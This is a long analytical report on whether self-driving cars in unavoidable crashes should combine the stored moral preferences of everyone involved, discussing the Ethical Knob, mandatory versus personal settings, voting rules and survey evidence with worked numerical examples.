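# Combining the moral preferences of everyone involved in a self-driving car crash

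## Who sets a car's priorities in an unavoidable crash

A self-driving car is a car whose software does all of the driving, with no person supervising it. Such cars are at levels 4 and 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "autonomous" only for those two levels. Companies already run driverless taxis in parts of California and China. In some crashes, a driverless car's software will have a choice about who bears the danger. One proposal is that the car should choose by combining the moral preferences of everybody involved, whether they are in the car, walking past it or in another vehicle. Each of them would have recorded in advance how a car ought to weigh harm to different people, or somebody else would have recorded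 it for them.

### When a collision is unavoidable

In an unavoidable collision, every manoeuvre still open to the car puts someone at serious risk. Better software makes such collisions less common. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, a 2022 paper on who should choose the manoeuvre, gives the behaviour of other road users as the reason to expect that some will still happen. For example, a pedestrian who steps out a few metres ahead of a moving car may leave it no harmless option.

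A self-driving car cannot always avoid an ethical choice by braking or handing control to a person, as the philosopher Patrick Lin argued in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016). On a wet road, or with a lorry close behind, hard braking can be more dangerous than steering. Some simulator experiments suggest that a person who was reading or napping needs up to 40 seconds to grasp the situation again, while a typical accident leaves one or two. Some critics reply, from the physics of vehicles, that a full emergency stop is the best manoeuvre in effectively every case of this kind. If they are right, most of the ethical problem disappears, because the car would brake whoever stood ahead. Lin considers the weaker claim that braking would resolve most emergencies, and answers that some would still call for "crash-optimization", his term for choosing the course likely to do the least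 harm.

The choice becomes an ethical one when the car still has more than one option and the options put different people at risk, according to *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018).

Ordinary traffic has a milder version of the same problem. A car that keeps a little further from the kerb gives a cyclist more room and oncoming drivers less, which shifts a small risk from the cyclist to the drivers, though on nearly every trip nobody gets hurt. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) separates dilemmas of normal driving, such as how heavily to brake, from dilemmas in which harm to at least one person is unavoidable. People may also judge the two differently. In a representative German survey about driving manoeuvres, Krügel and Uhl (2022) found that respondents were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road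 users. That is encouraging for everyday risk-sharing, but the same people might not accept a nine-in-ten chance of death.

### How rare such crashes are

Most writers on the subject think unavoidable collisions rarely leave a real choice. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, call such dilemmas "extreme and rare" and focus on everyday conflicts, such as when a car should bend a traffic rule for safety or efficiency. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) likewise treats ethical choice in an emergency as only a small part of what a car's software needs. An older World Economic Forum article, *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), argues that these dilemmas are rare because several things must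 coincide, beginning with a driver who notices the coming collision early enough to consider another path.

None of the three works supports these judgements with a measured rate. A blogger on self-driving cars, in a post called *Yikes*, asked for that measurement and offered a rough ceiling. He wrote that human drivers have about one fatality per two million hours of driving, mostly in single-car crashes. Fatal dilemmas can only account for some fraction of those deaths, and we can only guess how small it is. The share could be lower for driverless cars because they should get into fewer emergencies, or higher because they may notice more options in the ones they do get into.

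The rarity of unavoidable crashes lowers the stakes, but it doesn't settle what the software should do. Keeling calls the dismissive view the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and rejects it. Nyholm compares refusing to program for crashes to believing that the Titanic needed no lifeboats. A car in an unavoidable collision will still do something, and its behavior will follow from code that people wrote earlier, with time to think.

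### Ethics settings and the people who choose them

An ethics setting is the stored instruction that fixes how a car weighs harms to different people in an unavoidable collision. In Lin's account, it would be a cost function, a formula that assigns each possible manoeuvre an expected cost so that the car can choose the one with the lowest. He stresses that no measurement can supply the weights in the formula. Sensors can measure the distance to a pedestrian, and crash records can show how often an impact at a given speed kills, but how much a death inside the car should count against a death on the pavement is a value judgement. The manufacturer's programmers will make that judgement unless somebody else does.

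A personal ethics setting is one that the car's user chooses. Nyholm attributes the main argument for it to Jason Millar, who holds that a person's car should act as a proxy for that person's ethical outlook. Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" for choosing the setting. A mandatory ethics setting is a single setting that all cars must use. According to Nyholm, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defend this option on grounds of self-interest: everyone has the best chance of surviving an accident if cars coordinate how they crash, which they cannot do if each follows its owner's preferences. Lin objects to personal settings because some users would choose theirs on racist or otherwise unacceptable grounds. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which the law sets outer limits and people may choose within them, for instance to be more altruistic than the rules demand. This might make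 it easier to hold people responsible for the results of the settings they chose.

Behind the dispute lies the question of whose preferences should count. Call those people the electorate. There are three candidates.

- The user alone. This electorate goes with a personal setting, and the pedestrian in front of the car has no say in it.
- Society at large. Here a legislature, a regulator or a large survey would produce one setting for everybody. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to crash dilemmas, shows one difficulty, since it found that preferences vary widely between cultures.
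- The people involved in the crash, inside and outside the car. This electorate is different every time, and nobody knows who belongs to it until the emergency begins.

This report focuses on the people involved in the crash as the electorate and uses the other two electorates for comparison. Settings based on the preferences of those involved are hard to classify as either personal or mandatory. A law could require every car to follow the same procedure for consulting them, but the resulting weights would still vary from crash to crash.

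Such a procedure needs stored preferences. A stored preference is a record, made before any crash, of how a person wants harms to be weighed. The person supplies it, or someone else does so for them, as a parent might for a small child. It may be a single number or a preference vector, which is a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome (deaths, injuries, who broke the traffic rules). A computer can use these weights to work out how that person would rank the outcomes. The procedure also needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's preferences into one decision, for example by averaging everyone's numbers or taking a majority vote between manoeuvres.

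Strategic reporting means storing a preference other than one's sincere moral judgement to get a better result for oneself or one's group. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by reporting something other than what they want. People can still report strategically under a strategyproof rule, because what they want may differ from what they think is right. For example, a commuter may think pedestrians deserve priority but want above all to survive. She reports strategically if she stores a preference for her own survival, and a strategyproof rule gives her no reason to store anything else.

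### An illustration with one occupant and two pedestrians

An invented example, with probabilities chosen for easy arithmetic, illustrates these terms. Two pedestrians are suddenly in the path of a car with one occupant. An occupant is a person riding in the car, whether or not that person could drive it. If the car goes straight, each pedestrian dies with probability 0.3 and the occupant is safe. If it swerves, it hits a wall and the occupant dies with probability 0.9, but the pedestrians are safe.

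The example uses probabilities because real crashes involve them. In the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle, a runaway vehicle will kill either five people or one. Nyholm criticizes the puzzle partly because it treats the outcomes as certain, while the people who program a car must work with estimates of risk.

Harm to occupants is multiplied by the occupant weight w, a number from 0 to 1, and harm to people outside the car by 1 - w. Going straight causes 2 x 0.3 = 0.6 expected deaths, all outside the car, for a weighted loss of (1 - w) x 0.6. Swerving causes 0.9 expected deaths, all inside, for a weighted loss of w x 0.9. The car takes the manoeuvre with the smaller loss.

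| Occupant weight w | Loss if straight | Loss if swerving | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.18 | Swerve |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Straight |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.72 | Straight |

The two losses are equal when 0.6 - 0.6w = 0.9w, which gives w = 0.4. The car goes straight if w is above 0.4 and swerves if it is below.

At w = 0.5 an occupant's death and a pedestrian's death count equally, and the car still goes straight, since 0.6 expected deaths are fewer than 0.9. So in this case reducing harm and protecting the occupant lead to the same manoeuvre. The car would swerve only if the electorate counted a pedestrian's death as more than one and a half times as bad as an occupant's. Lin gives one argument for doing so, which is that whoever takes a driverless car onto public roads has introduced the risk and may therefore have a duty to absorb more of the harm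 than a person on foot.

The threshold depends on the odds as well as the values. It equals the expected deaths outside the car divided by the sum of the expected deaths from both options, here 0.6 / 1.5. If the software had put each pedestrian's chance of death at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the threshold would rise to 1.0 / 1.9, or about 0.53, and a car with w = 0.5 would swerve into the wall. An error in the risk estimate can therefore reverse the decision, just as a change in people's preferences can. The formula is a simplification because it counts only deaths and adds up expected numbers. Someone who cared about the chance that anyone dies would need different figures.

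### What regulators and companies currently state

Regulators have so far written rules about how safe a car must be overall. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking them (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Japan's representative had told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on a company's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests (session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

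The general standard in the UN text is safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". This standard covers how often and how badly cars crash. Dilemmas are presumably a tiny share of all crashes, so a fleet could meet it with w at 0.3 or at 0.7. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes the UN body's earlier scenarios as cases in which every road user benefits from the car's behaviour, so they don't address the choice of w either.

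The British government addressed the question more directly in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, which called an expectation of zero collisions unrealistic and proposed ten safety principles. Under the sixth, a self-driving vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and minimise the potential for harm when risks do occur. In the example above, minimising harm would most naturally mean w = 0.5 and a car that goes straight. The clause on disproportionate risk could count against that choice if pedestrians kept coming off worse, but the principle doesn't quantify "disproportionate". The principles are also only a draft; the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026) expected the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.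 Germany's government ethics commission addressed a narrower point in 2017, when it ruled out crash software that bases decisions on people's personal attributes (*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

Companies have grown more guarded. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the firm's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. After an outcry, Nyholm recounts, von Hugo claimed that reporters had taken his words out of context and that Mercedes had made no such decision. The industry's current position is that the choice will never arise. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, a former director at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, argued this to journalists in a video. He said engineers design the car never to react too late, which keeps it out of such situations.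 Twohig was not speaking for Waymo, but Caradisiac reports that Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes the premise that cars will face this choice.

Waymo's safety record supports part of this. The British consultation paper cites peer-reviewed research by the company, covering 56.7 million driverless miles, which found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. But "never too late" is too strong, because even a well-designed car can have no harmless option left. According to MotorBox's *Waymo vuole dimostrare che i suoi robotaxi sono più sicuri degli umani*, a Waymo taxi struck a girl near a school in Santa Monica early in 2026, after braking from 27 to 10 km/h. Waymo claimed, based on its own model, that an attentive human would have hit her at about 22 km/h. Nothing in that account suggests that the car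 had to choose between people.

Twohig also expects that only companies will be able to afford fully driverless cars in the near future. If so, the "user" in the debate about personal settings is a taxi passenger rather than the car's owner, and Millar's case for treating the car as a proxy for its owner's conscience looks weaker.

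## Extending the choice from the car's user to everyone in the crash

### The Ethical Knob

The Ethical Knob would let a passenger choose their car's ethics setting. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) described it in *The Ethical Knob*, mainly to work out its legal consequences.

The simplest knob has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In impartial mode, every life counts equally and the car takes whichever course kills the fewest people. In egoistic mode, the car always protects its passengers. Contissa and colleagues apply these positions to three crashes, assuming that each course is certain to kill someone.

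| Who dies if the car stays on course, or if it swerves | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians, or one passer-by | Passer-by dies | Passer-by dies | Passer-by dies |
| One pedestrian, or the passenger | Passenger dies | Preset default or random choice | Pedestrian dies |
| Several pedestrians, or the passenger | Passenger dies | Passenger dies | Pedestrians die |

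The knob makes no difference when the choice is between pedestrians and a passer-by. The passenger is safe either way, so the car minimises deaths.

The legal argument for the knob relies on the state of necessity, a defence that can excuse somebody who harms another person to escape a serious danger, as long as they did not cause the danger, had no other way to escape it and acted in proportion to it. Contissa and colleagues argue that a human driver who stays on course to save his own life could use this defence even if several pedestrians die. A programmer who wrote the same choice into the car's software was never in danger. It is controversial whether the defence covers the programmer when one life is at stake on each side, and Contissa and colleagues doubt that any jurisdiction would accept a program that kills several people to save one. The knob returns the choice to someone whose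 own life is at stake, so the defence may apply again.

The passenger could still owe compensation, and an egoistic setting would presumably raise the insurance premium. The manufacturer would have roughly the same liabilities as the maker of an ordinary car, unless the knob allowed illegal settings, a problem Lin (2014) had already raised in *Here's a Terrible Idea*. A human driver who hits several pedestrians instead of swerving into one passer-by can say that he only let the deaths happen. But a passenger who chose the setting loses that excuse because he decided in advance what the car would do.

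For crashes with uncertain outcomes, Contissa and colleagues propose a continuous knob that sets the occupant weight w. At w = 0.6, the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as a pedestrian's. Suppose swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5 and going straight would kill one pedestrian with probability 0.9. The weighted losses are 0.6 x 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 x 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 0.7 instead, the loss from going straight falls to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

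At an extreme setting of w = 0.99, the car would take a course certain to kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death, because 0.99 × 0.02 is more than 0.01 × 1. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the necessity defence would cover this, and they leave it to regulators and courts to limit how selfish a setting may be.

### Choosing a theory instead of a number

In *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, University of Sheffield engineers Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020) propose letting the user choose one of six ethical theories on the car's screen. They list eight concerns, such as harming as few people as possible, and rank them differently for each theory. The car stores the user's choice and, in an unavoidable collision, checks the available manoeuvres against that theory's ranking and legal requirements.

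| Setting | Highest priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Harm the fewest people | Limit the damage to any one person | Protect passengers and people outside equally |
| Distributive justice | Limit the damage to any one person | Harm the fewest people | Protect passengers and people outside equally |
| Deontology | Protect people outside, and children or incapacitated people inside | Harm the fewest people | Limit the damage to any one person |
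| Kantian | Protect people outside | Harm the fewest people | Protect passengers |
| Altruism | Protect people outside | Protect passengers | Harm the fewest people |
| Ethical egoism | Protect passengers | Protect people outside | Harm the fewest people |

Animals and objects come near the bottom of every ranking. The egoist setting is much more limited than the knob's: it applies only when there are as many people outside the car as inside, because Millan-Blanquel and colleagues hold that one life cannot outweigh two or more.

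The distributive-justice setting comes from John Rawls's theory that the worst position should be made as good as possible. Contissa and colleagues give an example where this conflicts with minimising deaths. Going straight would kill one pedestrian with probability 0.9, and swerving would kill each of three passers-by with probability 0.6. A utilitarian car goes straight, because that leads to 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 1.8 for swerving. A Rawlsian car swerves, because the person worst off then faces a risk of 0.6 instead of 0.9. They find this odd. Someone who did not know which of the four people they would be would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car went straight and a 45% chance if it swerved.

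The Sheffield proposal ranks concerns but doesn't specify how the car should weigh a small risk to one person against a large risk to another. The car is also supposed to pick the manoeuvre that complies with the most constraints, which is hard to reconcile with a ranking because a simple count ignores which constraints matter most. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues left testing to a later simulation.

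The names of the theories may also mislead users. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained driving software on two ethical frameworks. Their "Kantian" version treats staying on course as a categorical imperative, whereas a Sheffield car on its Kantian setting would swerve to spare a pedestrian ahead. Two cars showing the same label could therefore do opposite things.

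### Simulated cars with adjustable knobs

In *A Genetic Approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) had the car learn its own knob position from simulated collisions, aiming for a compromise between the passengers' ethical preferences and society's values. Each simulated car was a neural network, and a genetic algorithm improved the population by keeping the networks that did best and breeding new ones from them.

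According to *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, student notes on a lecture by co-author Andrea Loreggia, the car computes the weights itself. It uses the number of pedestrians, how badly each side might be hurt, who the passengers are and which moral attitude the passenger selected. A car earns a reward if it swerves where the average car would go straight, and a penalty if it goes straight where the average car would swerve. Because the reward depends on the average car rather than a fixed standard, a car only slightly less selfish than the rest would still do well in a very selfish population. The calculation includes the pedestrians' injuries but not their moral views.

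A separate simulation bears more directly on what people would choose. In lecture slides also titled *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor modelled road safety as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. They gave 1,000 cars random knob positions and simulated 1,000 generations, with 1,000 accidents in each. Each accident set one passenger against one pedestrian, and the cars adjusted their knobs based on experience.

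The preliminary results depended on how much an individual choice cost, whether through insurance, fines or a bad conscience. The population quickly became egoistic when the cost was low, converged more slowly when it was medium, and became altruistic when it was fairly high. The agents were simulated and the researchers chose their payoffs, so we can't infer from the results what a real insurer would have to charge. The results do suggest that a choice of setting with no cost attached tends towards selfishness.

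### Personal settings as a prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller reach the same conclusion by argument. They say that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* uses this game as the framework for experiments on how the chance of injury affects people's choices for self-driving cars.

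*Autonomous cars*, a set of student slides by Pan (2022), reproduces Gogoll and Müller's numerical example. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. In a dilemma, the expected number of deaths is 1 if the cars minimise harm and 1.5 if they are selfish. These figures make sense if one car carries two people, the other carries one, and each car is equally likely to be the one with the choice. A selfish car then kills two people if it has one occupant and one person if it has two, an average of 1.5. Each traveller's chance of dying is one in three with harm-minimising cars and one in two with selfish cars.

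Suppose one of the travellers, Johanna, can choose the setting of whichever car she is in. We can calculate her chance of dying in each case from the same assumptions.

| | Others minimise harm | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Her setting matters only when her car has the choice, which happens half the time. A selfish setting then always saves her, while a harm-minimising setting kills her if she is travelling alone, which has a probability of 1/3. So selfishness lowers her risk by 1/2 x 1/3 = 1/6 whatever the others do. But everyone else can reason the same way, and if they all do, each faces a risk of 1/2 instead of the 1/3 they would face if everyone chose the harm-minimising setting.

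According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gogoll and Müller expect people who start with a moral setting to notice that selfish people are taking advantage of them and eventually switch to a selfish setting. They propose a mandatory setting that tells the car to "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" The bioethics paper *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* also says that free choice creates a collective action problem, and adds that people might program their cars to save people like themselves.

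One reply is that a mandatory setting could lead to more deaths by putting people off self-driving cars. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey in Britain and Japan, every mandated setting attracted a smaller share of hypothetical buyers than a driverless car with no setting specified. If driverless cars prevent many ordinary crashes, wider use might justify allowing a few selfish settings. This argument relies on what people say they would buy, though, and many of them may take driverless taxis instead and might not ask about the setting.

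It is also doubtful that everyone would choose selfishly. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) found moral support for cars that sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians, and earlier experiments discussed in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found a weaker self-protective bias than one might expect. But the dilemma can still arise if enough people are selfish at the start to make the others feel exploited.

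A better reply, I think many economists would say, is to charge for selfishness.

The simulation in the lecture slides suggests this, and the sums could be small because the dilemmas are rare. Suppose Johanna has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being in such a dilemma, and would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. The selfish setting is then worth less than $2 a year to her, so a modest surcharge would outweigh it. This assumes that she thinks about the risk calmly, which people may not do when choosing how their own car might kill them.

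Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, proposes a compromise that combines mandated defaults with limited user control. Users would still have a choice, but the range of selfish settings would be narrower.

### The people who have no setting

Everybody in Gogoll and Müller's example travels by car, so their table has no row for pedestrians. Other people's settings affect a pedestrian's risk, but she has no setting of her own. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians.

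How a car's software distributes risk matters a lot to pedestrians. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared a planner designed to spread risk fairly with a selfish one that considered only the car's own risk, across 2,000 simulated scenarios. Switching from the selfish planner to the fair one reduced the risk to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, by more than it increased the risk to the car. Under a personal setting, the passenger could choose the selfish planner anyway, and the pedestrian could do nothing about it.

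Bracanović objects to personal settings on grounds of consent. He starts from Kant's rule against using people merely as means, which forbids treating people in ways they have not agreed to and would not agree to if asked. He can presume that a delivery driver agrees to be a means of getting a pizza, but not that the driver agrees to be run over so that somebody else's car avoids the back of a truck.

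Bracanović makes a similar objection to mandatory settings, using a thought experiment in which a committee of experts can freeze time in the middle of a crash and decide at leisure whom the car should hit. If the committee did not consult the people affected, he argues, it too would be using them merely as means. This leaves open whether the objection would still hold if the committee did consult them.

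### How a scheme that counted everyone would work

No published design appears to answer that question by combining the stored preferences of the people in a car crash. *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) describes the closest parallel, a traffic-light controller that acts every five seconds and polls the road users present each time. Each user's preference stays fixed, but the group polled changes as people come and go, and so do the weights the controller uses. The preferences are a little like moral ones because they cover everybody's waiting time, not only the user's own. The stakes are much lower than in a crash, and a user who is outvoted is polled again five seconds later.

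*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a system in which society votes on what a self-driving car should do. It learns a model of each voter's values from their answers to crash dilemmas, summarises the models, and applies a voting rule when a car faces a new dilemma. The Moral Machine supplied the data, about 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million voters, or roughly 14 each. These voters need not be involved in the crash. A scheme for the people involved would still vote using stored preferences, but would count only theirs.

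People could first store an occupant weight or a preference vector, long before any crash. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives example vectors for two people. One would rather sacrifice pedestrians than passengers, so her vector has a positive weight on outcomes in which pedestrians die. The other would rather sacrifice passengers, so his weight on the same feature is negative. Both have a negative weight on the number of lives lost.

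A computer would use these weights to score each outcome. As an invented example, suppose hers are +3 if the victims are pedestrians and -1 for each death. Two pedestrian deaths score 3 - 2 = 1 and one passenger death scores -1, so she prefers to save the passenger. Five pedestrian deaths would score 3 - 5 = -2, so she would then prefer to sacrifice the passenger. His weights are -3 and -1, so two pedestrian deaths score -3 - 2 = -5 and five score -3 - 5 = -8. He would sacrifice the passenger in both cases.

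When a collision becomes unavoidable, the car has to identify the people involved. A natural definition includes anyone whom at least one available manoeuvre would put at serious risk, which in the earlier example means the occupant and both pedestrians. The car then retrieves their stored preferences, or fills in a preference for anyone who has none. It may not be able to do this in the second or two available, which is a serious engineering problem.

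Next, the car combines the preferences. The traffic-light system has two simple rules for this. Under majority voting, the option with more votes gets all the weight. Under proportional voting, each option gets a weight equal to its share of the votes, so a two-to-one split gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. With occupant weights, the car could also take an average. If the occupant stored 0.7 and the two pedestrians each stored 0.2, the average would be 1.1 / 3, or about 0.37.

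Finally, the car acts on the threshold, which was 0.4 in that example, so it swerves and puts the occupant at risk. Under a personal setting of 0.7, it would have gone straight and put the pedestrians at risk, so including everyone in the crash reversed the decision.

Extending the choice to everyone in the crash also complicates the legal argument for the knob, which relied on one person choosing to protect their own life. Here the manoeuvre follows from three records, and the pedestrians whose records were decisive never chose to make the car swerve on that day. A court might look instead at whoever required or designed the combining procedure. That person was in no danger, like the programmer whom the knob was supposed to relieve of responsibility.

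### Children, visitors and people who never chose

Many people on the road will not have stored a preference of their own. A parent could store one for a small child. Parents already act for their children in Contissa and colleagues' account, since a driver could turn the knob when a child is on board.

However, a vote for each child would give parents a lot of influence. Suppose a parent stores 0.8 for herself and for each of three children in the car, and the only pedestrian stores 0.2. The average is 0.68. If only the parent and the pedestrian had votes, it would be 0.5. The estimate of harm includes the children's lives whether or not they have votes, because three more people would be at risk if the car swerved, so giving them votes as well would favour the family twice.

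Millan-Blanquel and colleagues' deontological setting protects children without giving anyone a vote on their behalf. It ranks harm to children and incapacitated people in the car as highly as harm to people outside because, unlike healthy adults, they can't knowingly accept the risk of the journey. It doesn't do the same for children in other cars, because that would require the cars to exchange information about their passengers. For an adult who has lost capacity, a preference they stored earlier might be the best guide, although a guardian could have reason to think it was out of date.

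Foreign visitors pose another problem because their records may come from a country with looser limits on selfish settings, or be in a format that local cars cannot read. The host country could adjust foreign preferences to fit its own legal range and assign default preferences to visitors without a readable record. This is fair to locals, but a visitor's say would then depend on which country they are visiting.

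Adults who never got round to choosing could easily be the majority. How they are treated can decide the outcome of a crash, for instance if the second pedestrian in the example above has stored no preference.

| Treatment of the missing preference | Average occupant weight | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person out | 0.45 | Straight |
| Assume equal weight for all lives (0.5) | 0.47 | Straight |
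| Assume people on foot favour pedestrians (0.2) | 0.37 | Swerve |

Leaving people out would again deny a say to people at risk, which is the fault the scheme was meant to correct. A neutral default of 0.5 is easy to explain, but it may misrepresent the person. A model could instead predict what they would have chosen from the answers of similar people, much as the 2017 voting system predicts its voters' answers to dilemmas they never saw. But the model would probably judge similarity by age, sex or nationality, and Germany's ethics commission ruled out crash decisions based on personal attributes. Using those attributes to predict votes would let them influence the decision indirectly. A published default seems safer, as long as everyone understands that whoever sets it decides the votes of a great many people.

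### Do people at risk have a right to a say?

The case for counting everybody's stored preferences has three premises:

1. People whom a decision puts at risk should have a say in it.
2. A stored preference is an adequate say.
3. Combining these preferences treats everyone fairly.

If all three premises are true, there is a strong case for the car to act on the combined preferences of the people in the crash. Premises 2 and 3 depend on which preferences people would store and on the choice of aggregation rule. Premise 1 is a general moral claim, and it explains much of what seems wrong with letting the passenger decide alone.

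Taken literally, the premise is too broad. Every driver who pulls out of a side street puts other people at some risk, and nobody expects the driver to consult them. But a defender can restrict the premise to choices that are deliberate, could be lethal, and leave time to ask people beforehand. Crash settings meet all three conditions, so this objection does little to weaken the argument.

A more awkward problem is that having a stake in a decision is often a reason to keep someone out of it. A judge does not hear a case about her own house. Bracanović quotes John Stuart Mill's requirement that a person choosing between his own happiness and that of others be as impartial as a "disinterested and benevolent spectator", and someone about to be hit by a car is unlikely to be that impartial. But almost everyone uses the roads, so excluding interested parties would leave hardly anyone to decide,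 and democracies already let people vote on their own taxes. The objection is a reason to worry about self-interested votes, and perhaps to limit their effect, but it doesn't show that people at risk should have no vote.

Consent is harder to deal with. The scheme looked attractive partly because it gives a say to people outside the car, who never agreed to the passenger's setting, but having a say is not the same as consenting. A pedestrian who takes part in the procedure may still die as a result if their preference loses. Bracanović argues that majority opinion does not settle what is right, even in a referendum. A majority of three strangers in a crash does not settle it either. Someone who thinks that killing a person to save others requires that person's agreement will reject the scheme for the same reason they reject the knob. It will appeal more to people who think some risk is unavoidable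 and the question is how to share it fairly.

Who counts as "at risk", and so gets a vote, also depends on which manoeuvres the programmers permit. Suppose a car can brake towards a pedestrian in the road or swerve onto the pavement, where a cyclist is locking up her bicycle. If the software never drives onto pavements, the cyclist isn't in danger and there's no need to ask her. If the software allows it, she gets one vote among several on whether the car hits her. She would surely prefer a ban on driving onto pavements to a vote, but the people in the crash have no say in which manoeuvres are permitted.

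The most damaging objection is that premise 1 does not apply only to the people in the crash. Nearly everybody is at some risk from driverless cars before a crash, so a national vote on a mandatory setting would also give people at risk a say, without the need to identify anyone in an emergency. We need a further reason to give the vote only to the people in the crash, and the best one is probably that some people are much more exposed to the risk than others. Somebody who always walks might lose every national vote in a country where most people travel by car. She would have half the votes in a crash with a car carrying one person, but only a fifth if the same car were carrying four, although she would be in no less danger.

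## Moral judgement and self-interest in stored preferences

The case for counting everyone in the crash assumes that a stored preference gives each person an adequate say. Whether it does depends on what the record contains. If a form asks how a car should weigh harm to its occupants against harm to people outside, some people will give an impartial moral judgement about how every car should treat everybody, regardless of who is inside. Others will say what they want for their own safety, or answer as car buyers, who also consider the price and their children's safety.

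One person can hold all these views at once. Nadia, a hypothetical commuter, rides to work in a driverless taxi and walks everywhere else. The table shows the occupant weight (w) she would give in answer to each of four questions, and what a car using that weight would do if it had to kill either its one occupant or five pedestrians. The car swerves and kills the occupant if w is below 5/6, or about 0.83.

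| Question | Nadia's answer | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| How should all cars weigh harm? | 0.5 | Swerve |
| What would you want if you were in the car? | 0.9 | Straight |
| What would you want if you were on foot? | 0.1 | Swerve |
| Which car would you buy, if insurance cost more at higher weights? | 0.7 | Swerve |

All of these answers are honest, but a form with room for one number can record only one of them. In the earlier crash with one occupant and two pedestrians, the car swerved if the average weight was below 0.4. If Nadia is the occupant and both pedestrians have stored 0.2, storing her moral judgement makes the average 0.3, so the car swerves into the wall and she has a 90% chance of dying. Storing her wish as an occupant instead makes the average 0.43, and the car goes straight. The wording of the form could therefore determine who is put at risk, even if everybody fills it in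 honestly.

### Approving of a sacrifice and buying the car

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan measured the gap between moral judgement and consumer choice in six online studies for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

In the first study, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second study, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. When the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, 23% approved of it, and approval rose with the number saved.

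These answers only loosely determine a person's occupant weight. Somebody who would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, but not to save one, could have any weight from 0.5 to about 0.91. Two people in that range could disagree in every case with two to nine pedestrians. A form that asked only the survey's questions would therefore not give the car enough information to work out a person's preference in many crashes.

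In the third study, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with somebody else. Those who imagined a family member still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But when they rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each car, the median was 19 for one that minimised casualties and 50 for one that protected its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

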